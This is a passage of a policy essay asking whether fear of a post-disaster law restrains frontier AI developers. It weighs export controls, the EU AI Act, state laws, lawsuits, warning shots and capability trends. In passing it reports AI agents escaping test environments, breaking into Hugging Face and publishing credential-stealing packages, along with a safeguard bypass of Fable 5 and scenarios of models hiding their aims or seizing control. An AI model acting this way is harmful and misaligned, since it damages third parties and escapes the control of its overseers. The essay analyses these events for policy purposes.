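The results of AI political spending give some support to the claim that expected law restrains developers, because they suggest that money can't easily remove the threat of that law. The two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to HR NEWS's account of Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The networks had found out how much voters disliked data centres and AI. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the Republican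 Senate candidate in South Carolina lost despite that support. In September, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites the *New York Times*.

In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, and 32% wanted development to continue. If public opinion already makes lobbying difficult, lobbying would probably be harder after a disaster, when legislators would fear voters more than donors. A developer that understood this would have more reason to spend on prevention.

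The industry's campaign for federal preemption could still change what happens after a disaster. Leading the Future wants one national system that overrides state laws. States have often regulated AI sooner than Congress, as California did with companion chatbots. If Congress replaced their laws with only mild rules, states might be unable to respond to a later disaster, and a developer would have to worry about one legislature instead of 51.

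### Writing the law first

A company that expects a law can try to shape it by asking for it early. The Cato Institute describes how the aluminium company Alcoa testified in favour of mandatory climate legislation. An Alcoa executive said past progress should be taken into account when permits to emit greenhouse gases were allocated. Alcoa had already cut its emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level, so such a law would have rewarded it for past cuts.

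On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and a Senate investigation was beginning. OpenAI may have been trying to get a tolerable law before a worse accident brought a harsh one. But a national law might also spare it from following different rules in every state, bind competitors that would otherwise take fewer precautions, and help repair its reputation. Its leaders may also have concluded that voluntary safety was not working.

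Anthropic went further and wrote a bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. The framework on which Anthropic based the draft leaves out smaller companies. It applies to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

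The draft makes it hard for the government to stop a model. Officials would have to show that it could foreseeably cause over $1 billion in damage in the near term, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

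Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale. The government might still have been able to act, since the test concerns what might soon happen. A judge who saw agents escape and break into another company might accept that they could do far worse next time, but evidence from the Hugging Face break-in alone would probably not be enough.

The government had already made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 three days after release, which gives the company a reason to want a judge involved that is unrelated to any future disaster. Under the draft bill, officials would have had to prove their case in court first. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, although the groups Anthropic supported in the elections favour broader powers for the states. Anthropic may see no contradiction, because the bill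 borrows language from California's laws and would apply similar duties nationwide.

A draft like this can weaken the threat of a severe law even if Congress ignores it for years, because after a disaster legislators often turn to whatever bill is ready. If the developer in the earlier example came to expect a $5 billion law instead of a $50 billion one, the value of a precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points would fall from $25 million to $2.5 million.

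But the public might be safer if Congress passed the draft now. The duties to test and submit to outside review would apply before any accident, even to developers that had never worried about one. That added safety would come from regulation, though, so it wouldn't support the claim that fear of a future law makes such regulation less necessary.

### How to tell the motives apart

Too many motives could explain what companies have done so far. But each motive predicts something slightly different, and some of these predictions can be tested.

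| Main motive | What a developer would do |
|---|---|
| Fear of a post-disaster law | Help competitors become safer, and guard most against visible accidents that would alarm legislators |
| Liability | Guard against accidents it causes itself, especially where victims could sue |
| Customers | Fix failures that customers notice, and advertise the improvement |
| Staff | Change course after resignations or internal protests |
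| A coming share sale | Avoid scandals before the sale, and perhaps relax afterwards |
| Sincere concern | Pay for precautions that nobody will see, even against harms unlikely to bring a law |

Helping competitors make their models safer is a useful sign that a company fears a new law, because a company that fears only lawsuits has little reason to do it. A company sincerely concerned about safety would also help competitors, so researchers would also need to look at which dangers developers choose to work on. If a data theft and a fatal accident would do equal harm, but only the deaths would bring a severe law, a developer that cared only about the law would spend almost all of its safety budget on preventing the deaths.

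The midterms could provide another test because they suddenly made AI legislation more likely without making any model more dangerous. If fear of law strongly affects developers, they should have tightened their testing in the following months, particularly those most exposed to new federal rules. Researchers would have to allow for incidents and new models in the same period, and for the chance that developers were preparing for an ordinary law they expected in 2027. Researchers could similarly compare Anthropic's conduct before and after its share offering.

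Internal records would be better evidence than any of this. Minutes of the meetings at which OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra could show whether anyone mentioned Congress and, if so, whether it was before or after the decision. Lawsuits or Senator Hawley's investigation might make such records public. The records would still need careful reading, because an employee who wants a delay for moral reasons may tell the board that it would help the company politically.

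## Is the expected law stronger than the powers governments already hold?

A law passed after a disaster might hurt a frontier developer more than most penalties it faces today. But most existing powers don't depend on a disaster, and they let governments punish the company at fault instead of the whole industry. In June 2026 the US government used one of them to take Anthropic's two newest models offline within hours. Governments have hardly used the others against frontier developers, though, so the advantage of existing powers over the expected law is smaller than that episode suggests.

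### What deters companies

Deterrence researchers usually judge a penalty by its certainty, speed and severity. Because developers would share the penalty of a post-disaster law, it also matters here whether a penalty falls on the culprit.

Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concludes that the chance of getting caught deters ordinary crime more than the severity of the punishment does, and finds much less evidence about the effect of how quickly punishment follows. Companies seem to behave similarly when inspectors can find their violations. Shimshack and Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005) estimates that one additional fine for water pollution cut the violation rate among a US state's pulp and paper mills by about two-thirds over the following year. Mills that were not fined improved almost as much as the one that was,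 apparently because they now believed that the regulator would act.

Other research is less encouraging about penalties of any kind. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) found that fear of punishment explained little of how well Australian nursing homes followed the rules. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016), a review of studies of corporate crime, found the most consistent effects where governments combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties. All this work concerns fairly common violations, so it is only a rough guide to how companies treat the risk of a rare catastrophe.

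For the hypothetical developer facing a possible $50 billion law, a precaution that lowers the chance of the law by 0.05 percentage points is worth $25 million. If the law would arrive in five years and the developer discounts future costs by 10% a year, that value falls to about $15.5 million. This 38% reduction from delay is much smaller than the 99.95% reduction, from $50 billion to $25 million, that comes from the precaution's small effect on the law's probability.

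### Two models switched off within hours

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. That Friday, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Associated Press called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026).

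The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said the technique made a "cyber weapon" usable. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

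Anthropic thought the technique was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in one case the researchers had got Fable 5 to write code that exploited a software flaw, and that every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it still changed the product by training a new filter. The filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also meant that harmless coding requests were refused more often.

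Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and assign staff to work with government evaluators.

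This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that expected law restrains developers more than any existing power. Nobody had died, Congress had passed nothing, and the penalty fell on a single company. Officials could also withdraw the penalty once the company had made changes, which they could not do with an act of Congress.

The order may have influenced OpenAI too. Two weeks later, the White House asked it to initially limit GPT-5.6 to customers the government had approved. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) described this as the first such request before a release. OpenAI agreed but said it did not want this to become the "long-term default", according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). It released the model widely on 9 July after more government testing. *Trump administration lifts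 restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) reported that a White House official insisted "no such permission is required or granted".

OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models after a refusal. Like the paper mills, it could learn from a penalty imposed on another company. Executive Order 14409 gives testers no veto, but the federal testing body belongs to the Commerce Department, which had just shown it could impose something close to a veto.

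That control over releases did not cover OpenAI's internal tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, which was already under way the day OpenAI released Sol to the public.

### Was the order lawful?

The legal basis for the Anthropic order was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. Commerce had often sent such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

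Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use Commerce feared. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

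More basically, using a model may not count as an export at all. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department had previously said that cloud computing was a service outside these rules.

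The government could argue that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the rules don't treat sharing a program's machine-readable code as this kind of export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed for cyberattacks. That might justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters didn't work. He still finds the overall legal framework plausible.

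No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, which used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

In November, Commerce claimed wider authority over remote access to advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it believed it needed the bill. The new rule covers chips and servers, not the use of a model. It also removed a listed control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule gives Commerce no clearer authority to repeat the Fable order, though the department may be bolder than before.

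### An unpredictable sanction

The order was also a weak deterrent because nobody could tell what would trigger the next one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only orally. It wrote that if the government treated every narrow bypass this way, developers could release almost no new models. It accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

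Passing government tests had not protected the company either. CEPA, a Washington foreign policy think tank, notes that American and British officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. If a developer can cooperate with testers and still lose its model three days after release, it has less reason to expect cooperation to protect it.

Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. If a sanction depends on a company's relations with the administration, executives may improve those relations rather than their safeguards.

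An unpredictable power can still frighten a company. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the risk of another shutdown could have interfered with Anthropic's plan to sell shares. But the same fear would improve safety more if the government published a standard and let companies appeal.

### Europe's slower and clearer powers

The European Union has a statute that sets out duties and penalties in advance, which the American order lacked. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

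For a developer with turnover of $70 billion, the maximum fine would be $2.1 billion. This is much less than $50 billion, but it might deter the developer more. It would match the expected law's $25 million incentive if the precaution made the fine about 1.2 percentage points less likely. If the developer expected to be fined only a tenth of the maximum, the precaution would have to make the fine about 12 points less likely.

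Losing the European market could be worse than the fine. If the same developer earned a fifth of its revenue there, each day of exclusion would cost it about $38 million in sales.

The Commission has begun to use these powers, but cautiously. Its AI Office sent developers formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described information requests as the first step and said investigations were also possible, though several news outlets had already called the requests an investigation. When Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*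 covered the requests in October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction, and no fine has been reported since.

The Commission may also lack authority over the tests that went wrong. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the European market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that an official answered that the Commission would not apply the act during testing, but that the act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. OpenAI or Anthropic could challenge that reading in court.

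Certainty also depends on regulators hearing about an incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the act requires developers to report "serious incidents" but defines these mainly by harms such as deaths, injuries and physical damage. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not an incident in May, when its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Virkkunen said Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press.

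### State laws, federal investigators and the courts

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes these laws as focusing on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The penalties are small for companies as large as the frontier developers. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeated violations.

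SB 53 also did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. LawAI recommends that they report such events even if nobody is harmed, and that the duty cover all of a frontier developer's models, because SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the main model in the break-in exceeded that threshold. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it a month after admitting that its agents were responsible for the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

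California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead used much older law when he sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

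The suit matters because it concerns an internal test, which neither the export order nor SB 53's reporting rule covered. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more to the company than the money. But Bonta has not won yet, and a court might decide that this old law doesn't apply.

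The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. It has occasionally gone further, as in a 2021 settlement that required the photo app company Everalbum to delete algorithms it had built with users' photos. A similar order would be very expensive for a frontier developer, but the inquiry has not produced a public case.

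Finally, people harmed by an AI system can sue the developer under tort law. In principle this deters well, because a developer found at fault must pay damages that rise with the harm. But victims may have trouble proving that the developer was careless or that its model caused their loss, and a case can take years.

Liability also deters companies less when a disaster is very large. A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it causes, and the part it can't pay doesn't deter it. For example, a developer worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can lose no more than $100 billion, a tenth of the harm.

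The same limit weakens the threat of post-disaster law. If lawsuits have already taken the developer's entire $100 billion, a later law costing each company $50 billion can take nothing more from it and would hurt only the companies that survived. If the damages were $80 billion, the developer would have only $20 billion left to lose. Expected law therefore adds most to a developer's caution when an accident would outrage the public but lead to small damages, or when the developer thinks it could win in court.

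### Could the expected law strengthen the old powers?

A defender of the claim can object that existing powers and expected laws aren't separate restraints. Regulators may use existing powers more aggressively when they think a new law is coming, because they want to look effective or show legislators where those powers fall short. Companies may give in to a weak regulator sooner if they fear resistance will lead to a statute. Measuring each restraint separately would then credit existing powers with some of the expected law's influence.

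California offers some support for this. In September Bonta announced his investigation of OpenAI and joined attorneys general from both parties in a letter urging Congress to regulate large AI models. He subpoenaed OpenAI soon afterwards. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announces the subpoena and mentions the letter. Just Security notes that Commerce's private letters have often preceded public export rules. A company that receives one may therefore reasonably expect broader restrictions.

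The other cases fit less well. When the Trump administration restricted Fable 5, it opposed mandatory licensing, and the Hugging Face break-in had not happened yet. Just Security suggests that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no alternative to one-off orders, so officials may have stretched an old power because they did not expect a new one. Europe's powers took effect on a date the AI Act had set two years earlier. According to Axios, the FTC's inquiry started before OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in.

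Existing powers can also reduce the pressure for a new law, as they may have after *Deepwater Horizon*. If the expectation of a law restrains developers by making regulators bolder, those regulators must already have powers to use, which is a reason to give them better powers rather than rely on fear of a disaster.

### Does expected law restrain developers more?

The table compares the existing powers with the law that might follow a disaster.

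| Restraint | Certainty | Speed | Severity | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on a model | Hard to predict, and legally doubtful | Hours | Two leading models offline for 18 days | The company that receives the order |
| EU AI Act | Clearer duties, but disputed reach over internal tests | First requests after three weeks, no reported fine | Up to 3% of turnover, or loss of the market | The company in breach |
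| State frontier laws | Low for incidents without injuries | California requires reports within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation in California | The company in breach |
| California's unfair competition law | One suit pending | Suit four months after the break-in | Small penalties that can add up, and court orders | The company that loses in court |
| FTC | Inquiry open, no public case | Usually slow | Court or agency orders, then fines for breaking them | The company that breaks the law |
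| Tort liability | Depends on proving fault and causation | Often years | Up to everything the company owns | The company at fault and its insurers |
| Expected post-disaster law | Needs a disaster and then enough votes | Months or years after the disaster | Unknown, possibly very high | Every developer |

The expected law is not stronger than every power governments already hold. Export controls changed Anthropic's safeguards in under three weeks, and no change in a developer's conduct can be traced so clearly to fear of a post-disaster law. If an 18-day shutdown would cost a developer $500 million, a precaution that made a shutdown five percentage points less likely would be worth $25 million, as much as the same developer would gain from reducing the risk of the $50 billion law. Anthropic's experience suggests that a five-point reduction is plausible, at least for a company that has already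 refused a request from the White House.

The claim is more plausible when the expected law is compared with the weaker powers. A $1 million fine under SB 53, even if it were certain, would give the hypothetical developer far less reason to act than the expected law does. The FTC inquiry and Bonta's suit may come to nothing, and a company may think it can hide a small incident from EU regulators. A developer that takes the risk of disaster seriously could reasonably fear Congress more than any of these.

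Expected law could therefore supplement the weak powers governments already hold, but it is not a substitute for a regulator that can say in advance what would lead it to stop a release, and then stop it.

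## Does the threat work in time?

A developer can react today to a law that Congress might pass in 2030, after a disaster. A burglar who stays at home because he fears prison is also reacting to a sentence that no judge has passed. Critics often treat the law's timing as a decisive objection, but the objection succeeds only if managers have some reason to ignore the penalty beforehand or the disaster leaves nobody able to impose it.

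### Why managers might ignore a distant law

Managers who consider a disaster nearly impossible will hardly think about the law that would follow it, as the nuclear utilities showed before 1979. Trout finds overconfidence in frontier AI, a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. He also finds availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Developers have no AI disaster to remember, and they may find the break-ins of 2026 reassuring because nobody died even though the agents escaped.

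Executives may also leave before the law passes. Suppose a chief executive expects to stay for three years, the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, and severe law would follow 17 months later, as it did after the *Exxon Valdez*. She has about a 3% chance of being in charge when a disaster happens, but only about a 1.6% chance of still being there when the law passes, because the disaster would have to happen in her first 19 months. The delay does weaken the threat here, at least for an executive who doesn't care what happens after she leaves. If the company pays her partly in shares, she will lose money as soon as the disaster happens, because investors will mark the shares down.

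The judgment-proof problem weakens the threat too. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful or to insure themselves. For example, a chemical company worth $2 million might have a 5% chance each year of a leak that would do $20 million of damage. A better valve would prevent the leak and cost $300,000 a year, well below the expected damage of $1 million a year. But the company can lose only its $2 million, so its own expected loss is $100,000 a year, and it does without the valve.

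A struggling AI developer may be in much the same position. If it will run out of money next year unless its new model succeeds, a severe law can take little from it that it wasn't about to lose anyway.

### When nobody is left to pass a law

The larger the disaster, the smaller the threatened penalty is relative to the harm. Leaving lawsuits aside, a law that costs a developer $50 billion penalizes it 50 cents per dollar of harm if the disaster does $100 billion of damage, and 5 cents if it does $1 trillion. If the disaster kills everyone, or AI systems take control and people cannot regain it, no legislature will punish anyone. Tan says the same of any liability that depends on such an event, since "there will be no one alive to pay out".

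The executives would die too, and that prospect should frighten them more than any statute. Any restraint would then come from fear of death rather than from expected law. Tan's model implies that even this fear will not slow a developer that is sure a competitor would take the same risk.

A legislature might survive a disaster but respond too late. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that favours an immediate halt to more capable AI, describes a severe pandemic that overwhelms society without slowing AI development much. By the time legislators turned to AI, it might be too late to prevent something worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control over AI and the undermining of liberal democracy. Any of these could leave a legislature too weak to punish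 a developer.

A defender of the claim can reply that the same precautions may prevent both small and large disasters. A developer that contains its models properly because it fears a scandal over fifty deaths may also prevent a disaster that would kill everyone. Tan gives this reply some support. In his account, survivable and existential disasters come from the same failure, an AI whose goals differ from human ones, so deterring unsafe deployment makes both less likely.

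Some precautions against an embarrassing incident, such as securing the environments in which developers test their models, plausibly also protect against a model that conceals its aims until nobody can stop it. This is much less plausible for a filter that refuses requests for help with hacking, which makes an incident less likely but does nothing about such a model. A developer that feared only the law would tend to choose the filter.

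Politicians might also act before any AI disaster, because it could kill them. *Warning shots* argues that people wrongly compare AI with dangers that politicians could safely ignore. It compares AI instead with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had detonated one. That offers little reassurance, since those governments responded by building the weapons. The essay notes that the United States and the Soviet Union both said after the war that they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but couldn't agree on the details. It would be better if politicians did act in time on AI, but developers would then be obeying an ordinary law passed before a disaster.

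### Could a smaller disaster come first?

Many people hope for a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to alarm the public but small enough to recover from. Severe law would then come too late to prevent the first disaster, but it would be in place before the worst one.

*Preparing for a warning shot* says that early writers on AI safety, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, tended to assume the situation would go very quickly from seeming fine to being beyond recovery. It argues that this looks less likely now, because AI models are good at some tasks and bad at others and progress may be gradual. A model capable enough to do harm but too clumsy to get away with it could provide a warning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit that description fairly well.

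Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down, so a warning shot would almost have to come from a much weaker AI. People might then act only against that kind of AI. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon, and Congress could respond by regulating laboratories that make DNA to order without restricting the race to superintelligence.

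People may also misread the warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions that an event must meet to serve as a warning. It must be likely, early enough for people to act on, visceral, sudden and unexpected. The public must blame AI for it and want less AI development afterwards, and somebody must have a policy ready.

A pandemic would be hard to blame on AI. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and they would find it even harder to show that an AI model had helped to design a virus. A pandemic might also make people more enthusiastic about using AI to find treatments. A cyberattack that cut off fuel or water would be easier to link to AI, but the public might blame the foreign government behind it, and companies would say that defenders need better AI too. The essay concludes that quite possibly no warning shot will lead to an adequate response.

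That conclusion may be too pessimistic when applied to this claim. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. But with five such events, the chance that at least one would meet them all is about 60%. In reality the conditions are connected, and according to the essay, people may get used to repeated incidents. The essay also sets a very high standard, a law that would prevent superintelligence, while a developer might fear a much weaker law.

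Experts can miss a warning as easily as the public can. According to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, several potential warnings have already failed because experts did not agree at the time on what was happening. Its author took ChatGPT as a warning immediately, but had already spent years thinking about what such a moment would mean.

Even a warning that everyone understands might speed up the race. Another essay called *Warning shots* uses Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, to show that institutions respond to shocks more than to forecasts. By 1959 the annual budget of America's National Science Foundation had tripled. The American government responded to the shock, but it did so by competing harder. An AI disaster would show how powerful the technology is, and some governments might conclude that they needed more of it.

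Tan thinks a warning shot would change very little by itself. Each player would then expect a catastrophe to be worse than it had thought, but in his model a larger shared loss doesn't make anyone wait, and it may even hurry a player that trusts its own system more.

Tan's argument about warning shots concerns only the size of the loss, *D*. A warning shot could also make players doubt their own systems, which would lower π, the chance that a system is safe. In the earlier example, deploying costs $10 billion and the follower gets a tenth of the prize. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the prize value at which players want to deploy first rises from $15.6 billion to $25 billion, which restrains them a little. But if *D* is $100 billion, the prize value at which the leader breaks even rises much further, from $41.7 billion to $133 billion. The players would wait longer but still deploy in many cases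 where they expected a loss.

In Tan's view, a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to bring either liability for whoever deploys an unsafe system or a rule that the winner must share the prize. For a winner-take-all race with *D* at $100 billion and π at 0.8, he calculates that players want to deploy first once AGI is worth $12.5 billion. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until it was worth $62.5 billion. To make the players wait that long, the extra liability would have to be twice *D*, or $200 billion, because the leader would otherwise ignore the follower's losses. Guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize would have the same effect.

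Tan admits that nobody could provide twice the cost of global ruin. The sum is at least finite for a survivable disaster, and a smaller liability would still help. In his model, a post-disaster law would not be enough if it burdened every developer equally, but it might be if it made whoever caused the next disaster pay.

In other models of the race, a warning has a better chance of working. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. If these models are closer to the truth, a warning shot could help by showing each side that the other is frightened too.

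The essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* takes the opposite view to Tan's. It rejects the argument that governments would ignore an AI disaster because they did little about future pandemics after COVID-19. It argues that pandemics seem natural, whereas an AI disaster would give the public and the media a company to blame. It expects AI research to be nearly shut down if they could blame millions of deaths on a big technology company's AI lab. It predicts a response more like the one to the attacks of 11 September 2001, including new agencies and "a war in the wrong country".

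The point about blame is good, although the public blamed BP for *Deepwater Horizon* and Congress still passed no major drilling law. The essay's other main example is Three Mile Island, where it repeats the popular account that regulation after the accident made new plants unaffordable. Its author also doubts that an AI able to kill millions would stop there, so the disaster that would bring the shutdown may never come. One commenter agrees that a large disaster would bring strong regulation but worries that a small one would not, and thinks small disasters from weaker AIs are more likely. Events since the Hugging Face break-in are consistent with that worry.

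### How far AI would advance before the law

Even if a warning shot did lead to severe law, the law would apply to more capable models than the one that caused the alarm. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time, from the UK AI Security Institute in May and Anthropic in June, were both about four months.

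If the length doubles every four months, it becomes about 19 times as long in 17 months (4.25 doublings). The table shows how much the answer depends on the doubling time.

| Time until the law passes | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 8 times | 5 times | 2.4 times |
| 17 months | 56 times | 19 times | 5 times |

METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, or two working days. Nineteen times that is 304 hours, or more than seven weeks of full-time work. Congress might hold its first hearing about a model that could complete two-day tasks, and pass the law when models could complete seven-week tasks.

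These figures are rough. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so it is hard to tell whether the trend has continued. A correction in March 2026 also lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. Most importantly, a model that can do tasks 19 times as long is not necessarily 19 times as dangerous. Safeguards may also improve, and a disaster might slow development before any law passed.

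The delay mainly affects how well the law protects against the next disaster. A law that required specific safeguards for today's models could be out of date when it took effect, though a general power to suspend dangerous models would stay useful longer. But fast progress can also weaken deterrence. A developer that expects to build AGI within a year may think it will be too powerful, or too useful to the government, to punish by the time a law arrives in 17 months.

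### Scientists who stopped before an accident

The best historical case for early restraint comes from biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In a July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments. Scientists generally complied, even though the technique had harmed nobody.

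About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines the next year.

Fear of legislation was part of the reason. Many of the scientists thought that if they didn't agree on rules themselves, outsiders would write harsher ones, and lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be liable for an accident. The fear was reasonable. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT, and in 1977 Congress considered several bills, though it passed none.

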